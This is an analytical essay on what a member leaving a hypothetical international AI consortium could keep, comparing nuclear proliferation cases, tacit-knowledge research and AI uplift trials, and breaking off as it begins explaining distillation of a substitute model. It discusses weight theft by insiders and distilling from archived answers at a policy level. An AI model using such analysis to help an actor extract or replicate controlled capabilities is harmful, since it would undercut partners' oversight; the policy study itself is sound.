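Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) cites a study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, which found the aid less important than many had claimed because Soviet technicians held back so much. Both views are plausible if the mines, plants and equipment mattered more than the lectures. China's success is weaker evidence for the value of returning scientists than it first appears, because China also kept the plants and equipment.

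China eventually left Dubna as well. Its representative announced the withdrawal at a meeting on 7–8 June 1965, and it took effect on 1 July, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notice of the Members of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (1965). By then China had already tested a bomb that Wang Ganchang had helped build. A longer notice period would not have changed what its scientists knew.

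### A. Q. Khan and URENCO

URENCO is probably the closest of these programmes to an AI consortium. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the company in 1971 to develop a shared technology for enriching uranium for power station fuel. Pakistan was never a member, but Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for FDO, the main subcontractor to URENCO's Dutch branch.

In September 1974 Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Later that year the Dutch branch asked him to translate documents about advanced German equipment, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to the designs, according to a timeline from the Carnegie Endowment (2005). His employer became suspicious and moved him to another job in 1975, but he soon left for Pakistan. Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted* recounts that he took charge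 of the enrichment project there.

All three ways of transferring knowledge could have helped Khan. He had lawful experience from his ordinary work at FDO. Many people also assume that he took secret designs, but the Dutch authorities never secured a lasting conviction. An official inquiry could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately kept or passed on secret data. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* presents that finding as an attempt to play down the affair. Prosecutors later charged him over two letters asking a former colleague for details of equipment, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. A court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because of procedural errors, Dawn reported.

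Khan's contacts may have been as useful as any document. Pakistan started buying parts from URENCO's European suppliers in August 1975, so it did not have to learn to make everything itself. Dutch officials assured American diplomats that their export rules covered the sensitive items, then admitted to "grey areas", according to a cable published by the National Security Archive. A report held by Laka says that Khan apparently kept using Dutch suppliers and middlemen for decades.

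URENCO did not make weapons, so Pakistan had to learn elsewhere how to build a bomb, and it also had to get its enrichment plant working. Pakistan first tested a weapon in May 1998, more than 22 years after Khan left the Netherlands, although foreign governments believed it could have built one much earlier.

Hymans argues that Khan's spying would have ended almost as soon as it began if his employers had followed their own basic security rules. URENCO's governments have since protected its secrets better, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). For an AI consortium, this case is mainly a warning about contractors, because member M's engineers would have permission to be there and M would be entitled to much of what they learned.

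### What the dates show

The time each state took depends heavily on when the clock starts.

| State | Lost access | Decided to build a bomb | First test | Years from losing access to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | August 1946 | January 1947 | October 1952 | 6 |
| France | About 1946 | Mid-1950s | February 1960 | About 14 |
| China | August 1960 (Soviet advisers) | January 1955 | October 1964 | 4 |
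| Pakistan | 1975 | 1972 | May 1998 | About 22 |

After losing access to its partner's work, China built a bomb in less time than Britain did, even though Britain's scientists had had the closest view of a working weapons programme. China had already been preparing for five years, with Soviet help, when it lost access. Britain was faster when measured from the decision to build a bomb, taking almost six years to China's almost ten.

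France took about five years from its decision to build a bomb, roughly as long as Britain, even though its scientists had never worked on a weapon. But it had spent the previous decade building reactors and training people. These dates probably reflect when governments committed themselves and what industry they already had more than what their scientists learned abroad.

### Trained people who did not produce a bomb

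*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) finds that almost every state with a successful nuclear programme sent some of its own scientists abroad early on, then brought them home to build the programme and teach others. These states rarely recruited foreign experts for important work. In South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, five laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

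However, Carrigan looks mainly at states that succeeded or made significant progress. These cases can show that foreign training is common among such states, but not how often it leads to a bomb. Estimating that would also require counting the states that had people trained abroad but did not build a bomb.

Canada hosted the Montreal Laboratory and had a working reactor in 1945, but it never made a nuclear weapon. According to University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab*, the laboratory contributed to weapons only indirectly, through British and French researchers who went home. Of Dubna's members in 1965, North Korea eventually built a bomb, but Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Mongolia never did.

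These countries are weak evidence that training is not enough, because most of them never seriously tried to build a weapon. Yugoslavia is a better test because, according to *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* (Potter, Miljanic and Slaus, 2000), it twice had a nuclear weapons programme under its communist leader, Josip Broz Tito. It received three research reactors and other sensitive technology from abroad. Its nuclear sector employed at least 1,300 scientists and engineers at its peak. In 1964 an official American estimate listed Yugoslavia among eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons, or soon would be able to, if they chose to.

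Hymans argues that foreign cooperation hastened the programme's collapse. Scientists who had worked abroad had reputations to protect, and they could not publish secret weapons research. They were also more willing to criticise their managers because they could find work elsewhere. Foreign laboratories had seen them work, so they could offer them jobs with more confidence than if they had only a written application. If managers responded by distrusting their best scientists or encouraging colleagues to inform on them, more scientists would want to leave.

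Hymans partly acknowledges the limits of this argument. He expects the effect to be strongest in badly managed programmes in developing countries, and thinks large countries such as China and India have enough scientists to absorb the losses. Yugoslavia's programme was also badly managed, so its failure cannot show how much damage the foreign ties did by themselves. Still, Yugoslavia did not get a bomb even though it had trained people, equipment and, at times, a government that wanted one.

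Statistical studies disagree about whether civil nuclear help makes weapons more likely. GAO's *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation*, a US government audit, concluded that nobody could accurately estimate the effect of US training, partly because nobody could know what the trainees and their governments really intended.

Money and political will explain much of the difference. British ministers decided to build a bomb in 1947, when the economy was in terrible shape, at a secret meeting that excluded the main economic ministers. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. After the Soviet Union withheld the teaching model, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had the nuclear ministry cut less urgent programmes and called on the whole economy to support the bomb.

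Britain again had people who had worked on a shared project when it left Galileo, but it made the opposite choice because the government was more willing to rely on the United States than it had been in 1947.

Trained staff therefore seem to make an independent programme possible or faster, but whether it happens at all depends largely on the government's commitment. That commitment also has to last. Yugoslavia, for example, started two weapons programmes but didn't finish either of them.

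### What Member M's engineers would learn

What M gained from its 40 engineers would depend heavily on the jobs they did at the consortium.

If they ran the advisor, they would learn how to keep thousands of chips working together, handle machine failures and protect the system from intruders. At home they could use these skills to run any large model that M bought or downloaded, but they would know much less about how to make one. Hymans notes a similar problem in some poorer countries that received foreign technology but learned only to operate a plant that others had built. M might be better off than those countries because it could download a copy of an openly released model, which is not possible with a reactor.

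If the engineers helped to train the advisor, their position would be more like that of the British scientists at Los Alamos. They would know which experiments had failed, how the team had chosen its data, and what it had done when a training run went wrong. That knowledge could save M from repeating expensive mistakes.

The consortium could limit how much knowledge people take home by dividing up the work, as the Soviet Union did when it let each specialist discuss only one part of the bomb. An engineer who spent three years checking data might know almost nothing about the rest of the process. Forty engineers spread across every team could piece together far more than 40 in one department, so M's partners would need to track which teams its people worked on as well as how many there were.

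Their knowledge would also age. The Soviet specialists taught a 1951 bomb design, which was old but could still produce a working weapon. A model that M trained with three-year-old methods might also work well, but it could be far worse than the latest version of the advisor. Anderson's worry about a dwindling asset would therefore apply to M's engineers from the day they left. This aging would matter less if M only wanted a model good enough for routine work.

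Engineers who only asked the advisor questions would learn the least about building a replacement. They would become good at describing problems and spotting answers that needed checking. They might also learn a lot about vaccines or chip factories, which would stay useful after M left. But they could easily get less practice than the physicists at Dubna, where Wang Ganchang's group used a machine that China could not have built, then did the long analysis itself. An engineer who receives a finished answer may never have to do the equivalent work.

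M might also gain from stolen files or supplier contacts, but the nuclear cases are a poor guide to their value. Khan's designs would have been useless without a factory and years of work. A copy of the advisor's weights taken by one of M's engineers would be much more dangerous, because M could run the advisor as soon as it had suitable computers.

Supplier contacts would probably be less useful to M than they were to Pakistan, because only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips and they are well known. M's difficulty would be getting permission to buy from them, particularly if its former partners controlled the exports. Its engineers might still know useful smaller suppliers, such as firms that prepare training data or cool data centres.

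None of this would help M if the engineers stayed abroad. Their colleagues at the consortium would know how good they were, so the best engineers would probably get the best offers. If M's own project were secret, returning might also mean giving up the chance to publish. Losing ten people could cause M to lose most of the knowledge it had hoped to bring home.

But M might not need all 40. Only a handful of scientists from the wartime project went home to France, and some of them played important roles in its nuclear programme. M would need to bring back a few people who understood different parts of the work, support them for years, and buy or rent computers.

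## Whether peaceful nuclear cooperation makes weapons programmes more likely

Carrigan's study of scientists trained abroad looked mainly at states whose nuclear programmes succeeded or made significant progress. To find out how often foreign help leads to a bomb, other political scientists have analysed data on every state in every year, including the many states that received help and built no weapon. Their results conflict. They counted different kinds of help, and some looked at whether a state started a weapons programme while others looked at whether it built a weapon.

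### Three studies that found a link

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Under these agreements, one state supplies another with technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. States that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish a weapon, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

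*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examines a much narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, which means help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that could produce such material by enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Training and reactors do not count. The study covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and measures whether they finished a weapon. In a given year, a state that had received sensitive assistance was about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb as a similar state that had not. Having heavy industry raised the chance about thirtyfold.

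The eightfold estimate depends on very few cases. Twelve states received sensitive assistance, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had the bomb by 2000. (North Korea, also among the twelve, tested one in 2006.) Kroenig acknowledges that the result is no longer statistically significant if any two of those three are left out, meaning chance could then explain it.

States can also get nuclear help from the IAEA, whose technical cooperation programme has supported training, equipment and expert advice since 1958. Researchers counted its national projects and checked whether each state had an active weapons programme in each year from 1972 to 2000. States with more projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as prospecting for uranium or designing reactors, were more likely to have a weapons programme. A typical state's chance of having one was 0.14% with the average of 0.7 fuel-cycle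 projects under way, and 0.75% with 4.1. For a state in Iran's position in 2000, the same increase in projects added 12 percentage points.

This analysis also casts some doubt on the other two, because neither civil agreements nor sensitive assistance had a statistically significant effect once the researchers included IAEA projects. But their data began in 1972, after China and Israel had acquired their weapons, and they measured whether a programme existed rather than whether it succeeded. Their result therefore has little bearing on Kroenig's finding.

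### When the wish for a bomb comes first

A state that already wants nuclear weapons may seek peaceful nuclear cooperation for that reason. Cooperation and weapons programmes would then be correlated even if cooperation did not make the programmes more likely.

Suppose that 10 of 100 states secretly want a bomb. Eight of them sign nuclear cooperation agreements, as do 20 of the other 90. Half of the states that want a bomb later start a weapons programme, whether or not they signed an agreement, and none of the other states do. Four of the 28 states with agreements (14%) therefore start a programme, compared with one of the 72 without (1.4%). A researcher who did not know which states wanted a bomb would find that states with agreements were about ten times as likely to start a programme, even though the agreements had no effect.

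Suppliers' choices can also make it look as though civil nuclear help leads to weapons programmes when it doesn't. According to *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009), states supply civil nuclear technology mainly for strategic reasons. A state with a dangerous neighbour might want a bomb because of that threat, and might get civil nuclear help because the supplier fears the same neighbour.

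Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing states that are alike in other ways. Kroenig matched recipients of sensitive assistance with non-recipients that had similar wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries, and found an even larger effect, more than thirteenfold. But matching cannot correct for secret intentions. A better test in the same article includes only the 18 states that had weapons programmes, since all of them had shown interest. Among these states, sensitive assistance made success about four times as likely. The drop from eight to four suggests that some of the original gap came from differences in what states wanted. The new estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1.1 times to 17.

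The study of IAEA projects checked the order of events instead. States with more fuel-cycle projects were somewhat more likely to start a weapons programme three years later, but those that already had a programme were no more likely to still have it after the same interval. The study took this as a sign that help encourages states to start programmes, while states that already have them seek help. The first part of that interpretation is doubtful, because a government can consider building a bomb for much longer than three years before it formally starts a programme, and may request uranium surveys in the meantime.

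Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, debated the claims of *Spreading Temptation* in the journal that had published it. Kroenig had already found evidence against one of those claims in the 2009 data, where states that had received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. One possible reason is that states give up the bomb in return for help with peaceful technology, which is the NPT's central bargain.

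### Why power reactors rarely led to weapons

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tested separately whether nuclear energy programmes are linked to starting a weapons programme and to finishing one. The first test covers 1954 to 2000, and the second compares the 17 weapons programmes that were active at some point after 1954. A state counts as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor in operation or under construction.

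| | With an energy programme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes that succeeded | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 15% | 52% |
| Years of a weapons programme in which the US imposed sanctions over it | 29% | 9% |

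States with nuclear energy programmes appear more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme, but they also tend to be richer and more industrial. When Miller took wealth and industry into account, their odds were only 40% higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. Heavy industry multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of the nine versions of the test, states with energy programmes were less likely to start a weapons programme, though none of these results was statistically significant either.

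These percentages are based on few cases. States started only about 15 weapons programmes in the period, and the 0.17% in the table represents one of them, Argentina's. The comparison of success rates is just as sensitive to a single case. Miller puts North Korea among the states without an energy programme, because work on its foreign-supplied power reactors began in 2002 and stopped a year later. Moving North Korea to the other group would make the success rates five in ten with an energy programme and two in seven without. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a modest one.

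Miller accepts that nuclear energy programmes make it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that they make it politically harder. Foreign suppliers and inspectors see more of what the state is doing, and the state has more to lose from sanctions. Most power reactors depend on imported fuel, so a supplier can threaten to cut it off. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands over their nuclear programme in 1977, most thought they had to accept them, because the United States controlled the fuel for reactors that would soon provide half of the island's electricity.

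The evidence on detection is less convincing. American agencies were not significantly more accurate about states with energy programmes. They underestimated these states less often but overestimated them much more often, in 48% of assessments compared with 15% for other states. The sample is also limited to 60 assessments that the government chose to declassify. Still, an overly suspicious supplier may discourage a weapons programme about as well as an accurate one.

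The studies by Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because signing an agreement is different from building a reactor. Between 1945 and 2003, 24 countries signed agreements on nuclear power but did not begin building a power reactor. Such a country may have gained trained people and contacts without depending on foreign fuel. It would then be somewhat more able to build a bomb and would have little to lose if its suppliers left.

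None of these studies counts a state that could build a bomb quickly but has not done so. Miller cites data on 21 countries, 15 of them with energy programmes, that developed enrichment or plutonium separation facilities without acquiring weapons. A study that counts only finished weapons records all 21 as having no bomb, although their neighbours might be more worried about how soon they could have one.

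The restraint that Miller describes could also weaken if buyers have more suppliers to choose from. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, links the spread of weapons to competition among suppliers, which can lead them to relax their conditions. Only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017 were American exports, although Washington could still threaten to withhold trade, aid or military protection. CNAS (2026), a report from an American think tank, also gives new reasons to doubt that past success in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons will continue.

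### Training, sensitive facilities and finished designs

The evidence is strongest for help with sensitive facilities. Weapons-grade material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and all twelve states on Kroenig's list received help with separating plutonium. This help can include skilled labour as well as equipment. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had assisted was fully operational.

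A finished design probably helps too, but these studies cannot show how much it helps by itself, because no state on the list received only a design. Israel, Pakistan and Libya all received weapon designs along with help with facilities. Israel and Pakistan built weapons, while Libya gave up its programme.

The evidence on general training is the weakest. Fuhrmann found that training raised the risk, but countries that train their scientists abroad often also want reactors and other equipment, and may have sought the training because they were already interested in weapons. Kroenig excluded training from sensitive assistance, so the eightfold estimate does not cover it.

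### What carries over to a shared advisor

The shared advisor's help would be broad, like the civil cooperation Fuhrmann studied, but it might also include answers as sensitive as a weapon design. A small part of the advice could therefore account for most of the risk. Fuel-cycle projects received less than 6% of the IAEA's project spending in 2010, but they were the ones linked to weapons programmes. If 6% of Member M's 100,000 answers were about building advanced AI, its partners might reasonably worry more about those 6,000 than about the rest.

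They would be better placed than the IAEA's members to notice. The US government flagged 1,565 IAEA projects between 1998 and 2006 as possible proliferation risks, and only 3% came with any description beyond a title. The advisor's operator could read the full text of every question if the consortium's rules allowed it.

The advisor only provides written answers, so it could give M designs but no facilities. None of the nuclear studies tested that combination. In an AI project, the closest equivalent to an enrichment plant is a large data centre full of advanced chips, and M might have to obtain one elsewhere before a detailed design was much use. The advisor's answers could help M far more if M already had such a data centre or was a host member.

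Studies of why states start nuclear weapons programmes are a poor guide to M, because few governments want nuclear weapons but many would like a better AI system of their own. M's partners could assume from the beginning that M had some interest in building one. They would learn more from studies of whether states that start a weapons programme finish it. Those studies suggest that specific help with the hardest step can matter a great deal, and that general industrial strength may matter more.

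Dependence on the advisor could restrain M as imported fuel restrained Taiwan. If M's hospitals and ministries used the advisor every day, M would hesitate to start a project that might end its live access. This restraint would last only while M was a member. After leaving, M would already have lost that access, and its partners would need another means of pressure, such as control over chips. The low rates that Miller found for states that depend on foreign suppliers should therefore not reassure M's partners about what it would do after leaving.

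None of the studies measured what happens when cooperation ends. Kroenig counts a state as a recipient in every year after it first receives sensitive assistance. Fuhrmann counts agreements cumulatively, so a training agreement from 1960 still counts fully in 1990. The study of IAEA projects gives a project no weight once it is over, but its results did not change with a cumulative count of projects or a yearly count of agreements. It is therefore unclear whether help keeps its value for decades or loses it within a few years, which is what M's partners would most need to know about its archive.

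## Tacit knowledge: whether written answers are enough to rebuild a capability

Member M's archive would contain only text. Whether M could rebuild a capability from it depends on how much of the necessary knowledge people can write down, and on what M's staff could do when a written answer did not work.

### Knowledge missing from documents

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. Dennis quotes Polanyi's summary, "we can know more than we can tell", in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. Polanyi had a political purpose. He feared that governments would take control of science, and he argued that they could never possess knowledge that only working scientists had.

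Riding a bicycle is a common example of tacit knowledge. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that most people who can ride could not explain how they do it, and that nobody teaches children with a long list of instructions. A list might help a little, but the child would still have to practise.

Other knowledge is missing from documents only because nobody thought to include it. According to Carrigan, Iran's engineers had plenty of information about centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but their machines kept failing and they didn't know why. They found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat had unbalanced them. Finding the cause probably took them weeks of work, although one written sentence would have prevented the problem.

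The difference matters for M because an advisor can supply a missing sentence, but it cannot practise on behalf of M's technicians.

### Copying a laser from published papers

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a new kind of gas laser that laboratories either got working or did not, which made it easy to see who had learned to build it. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, after operating it secretly since 1968. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

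For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he interviewed had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. Every laboratory with a working laser had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had hired somebody who had worked there. Collins mapped twelve such transfers of know-how, four of which involved a long-term move by a member of staff.

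Even visitors often failed once they got home, because their hosts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to cut the metal very precisely. A British group found this impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A group outside the sample built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

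Some of these failures occurred because scientists were protecting their lead, and had little to do with knowledge that is hard to write down. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves that its authors did the work but never lets anyone else repeat it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. M's archive should leave out less than those articles did, because M could have asked the advisor for as much detail as it wanted.

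Collins also mentions a later article that was unusually complete, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it when he wrote. The staff began by telephoning the authors to check that the tolerances were correct, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from a different material. M would not have anyone it could ask about such details.

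### Whether the world could forget how to build a bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the same idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted. They were answering the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Their argument has four steps:

1. Designing and building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as published physics.
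2. Tacit knowledge exists in people, who pass it on by working together.
3. If nobody designs or builds a weapon for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people who have this knowledge will die without passing it on.
4. Their successors would then have to reinvent the weapon, even if they still had the drawings and instructions.

Like those successors, M would have good documents and nobody to explain them. Most of the disagreement is about how much tacit knowledge weapons work needs.

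MacKenzie and Spinardi begin with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where in 1943 a physicist could explain the idea of an atomic bomb to new recruits in five lectures. The first plan provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, but within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. This growth shows how much work remained beyond the physics known in 1943. However, much of what the staff discovered was ordinary information that they could write down, so their number does not measure how much knowledge stayed tacit.

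They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers used programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would perform, and thought a prediction was pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured result. The designers relied on what they called judgment to decide when to trust the program. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a secret textbook but could not.

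These interviews are more direct evidence of tacit knowledge, but they come from people who had reason to present themselves as hard to replace. The designers were also refining advanced weapons, and a state that wanted only a crude one might need much less judgement.

The remaining evidence comes from states that tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's documents and Britain had scientists back from Los Alamos, yet each took longer to build a bomb than the Americans had. Both also had to start making plutonium, so the dates cannot show how much of the delay came from missing skills.

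Dennis describes the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos and the same national industry behind them, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Even this case doesn't settle whether written knowledge is enough, because the designers wanted to try new designs and materials. They might have done better copying an old weapon.

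MacKenzie and Spinardi accept several limits to their argument. States that start later know roughly how hard the task is, because others have already done it. Their engineers can bring useful skills from civilian nuclear power or other military work. A state prepared to take shortcuts might also build a crude weapon fairly quickly.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably would not stop a weapons programme, but would make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. That conclusion seems to fit the evidence better than the stronger claim that a state would have to start again.

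He also points out that a task can require less skill over time. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that any laboratory can buy. M could similarly buy some of the skill it lacked, if suppliers would sell to it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

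Livermore later tested how far a few people could get with documents alone. In the spring of 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources, and a third joined them in 1965. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. According to the National Security Archive, this was to prevent an expert's raised eyebrows from revealing whether they were on the right track.

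They finished their design in about three years. A weapons designer at the laboratory told them that, if built, it would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. Two other physicists at Livermore wrote a critique, and the Nuclear Museum reports that the laboratory's more detailed calculations disagreed with some of the team's. Government censors have removed most of the critique, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the errors were.

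The experiment is good evidence that a designer need not have learned from earlier designers. It is much weaker evidence about construction, because nobody built the weapon and the final report assumed that the country would have the necessary factories. James Frank, who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, since these three were among the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. They also knew from the start that such a weapon was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known.

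M would find the design work easier than they did, because the advisor might already have given it a finished design for whatever it wanted to build. Its difficulties would begin when it started building.

### What the advisor could and could not put in writing

A superhuman advisor could fill many of the gaps that Collins found. Experts leave out steps because they no longer notice them, or because they don't know the steps matter. An advisor that understood a laser better than its inventors might have worked out that rough electrodes would work, even if no document mentioned it. M could also ask it for a list of likely faults and a remedy for each.

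The advisor could not describe faults that did not exist when it wrote the answer. Two years later, a supplier might change a material, or a technician might connect a pump backwards. The advisor could probably diagnose either problem in seconds if M could report it, but M would have to find the cause itself after leaving the consortium.

Suppose a process has 20 steps, and M's staff get each step right 95% of the time by following the written answer. The whole process then works in about 36% of attempts (0.95<sup>20</sup>).

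| What staff can do when a step fails | Chance that a step ends well | Chance that all 20 do | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 36% | 2.8 |
| Fix half of the failures from notes in the archive | 97.5% | 60% | 1.7 |
| Fix nine in ten by asking the advisor | 99.5% | 90% | 1.1 |

These percentages are invented, and they leave out what M's staff would learn from each failure, but they show how the delay depends on the length of an attempt. Having only a written answer loses M less than two weeks if each attempt takes a week, but well over a year if each takes a year, as it might for a factory. This agrees with Dennis's view that missing skills slow a programme down without stopping it.

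Users of current AI models often need more than one answer. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

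A better advisor would need less correcting, so M's staff might follow up less often than these scientists did. M's archive would also include every follow-up question the staff had asked while M was a member, but nothing on problems they first met after M left.

### Trials of AI help with laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI advice helps people do practical work that is new to them. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience of laboratory biology. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teacher.

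The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks.

| | With AI and the internet | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
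| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

So few people completed the central tasks that the main result is almost uninformative. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and they finished growing cells about six days sooner.

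The findings on tacit knowledge are mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment in a way that text cannot. But more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected beginners to find hard without a mentor. Some practical skills may be easier to learn alone than people who learned them from a teacher assume.

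Bad advice also held the AI group back. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 are more accurate. The trial is therefore a poor guide to the most that written advice can achieve. Accurate advice might have had a much larger effect, though participants would still have had to learn the manual skills.

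AI made a bigger difference when people could do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with ordinary internet access answered about 5% of biology problems correctly, while those who also had AI answered more than 17% correctly. The exception was a test that required long written answers about virology, on which the two groups scored about the same.

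Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. One likely reason, given in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, is that everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A scientist has to show these to an AI advisor before it can help.

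None of this research tested whether people could work from an archive of saved answers alone. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could keep asking the models questions, and they sent an average of 23 prompts each per day. Sixty per cent also uploaded images. Four people prompting at that rate would ask about as many questions in a day as the whole of Member M. A trial that gave another group only the saved answers of earlier users would be closer to M's position after leaving.

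M would also presumably choose trained engineers, whereas the people in the trial were beginners. Engineers would be better at noticing a wrong answer and filling in a step the advisor had left out, so the trial results probably exaggerate how much M would struggle.

### Answers that M could use without help

M's archive would be most useful where the written answer is the finished product. If the advisor had given M a mathematical proof, M's mathematicians could check it without consulting anyone. If it had written a program, M could run it on its own computers. If the program failed, it would usually produce an error message that M's programmers could investigate at their desks.

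Even these answers depend on a trained reader. Collins notes that people who solve equations rely on rules that nobody taught them explicitly, such as the rule that x means the same in chalk as in print. In a later book, reviewed by Taber, he argues that much tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person. M would not lose that knowledge by leaving the consortium, since its engineers would still read the same journals and work with colleagues trained in the same way.

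An answer about a vaccine plant would stop being useful sooner. The advisor might have explained correctly why the plant was losing batches in 2027, but that explanation would be of little use in 2029 if the plant was losing them for a different reason. M's staff might still have learned from it how to look for the new cause.

Building an AI system would be a mixture of the two. Much of the work is software, which M could copy from its archive far more directly than Soviet physicists could copy a bomb. But a large training run uses thousands of chips, some of which will fail, and engineers must decide what to do when the model stops improving. Those decisions resemble the judgement that the weapons designers could not write down. (Using the answers themselves as material to train a model raises different problems.)

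M could also give its archive to an ordinary AI model, either commercial or downloaded, and ask it about new faults. The model would be less capable than the advisor, but it would have the advisor's explanations to work from. This would restore part of what M had lost, and would restore more as ordinary models improved.

M's best precaution would be to put its most important answers into practice before it left, while its staff could still report what went wrong. It would then have corrected instructions and people who had already done the work. If M only collected answers during its notice period, it might discover years later that a crucial one had a gap. M's partners could watch for these preparations if they were allowed to read its questions. For example, if an engineer asked why a pump had failed, M would presumably have installed one.

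## Whether a store of answers can be used to train a substitute

Member M's staff could follow the advice in its archive, but this would help only with problems the advisor had already addressed. M could also train its own model on the archived answers, hoping that the model would answer new questions much as the advisor would have. A model that did so would replace part of the live access M had lost, so M's partners would worry far more about this use than about the first.

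### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that learns the "student" and the model whose outputs it learns from the "teacher". AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). With an archive like M's, the basic method would have five steps:

1. M chooses a student model that can already read and write, and gives it a question from the archive.
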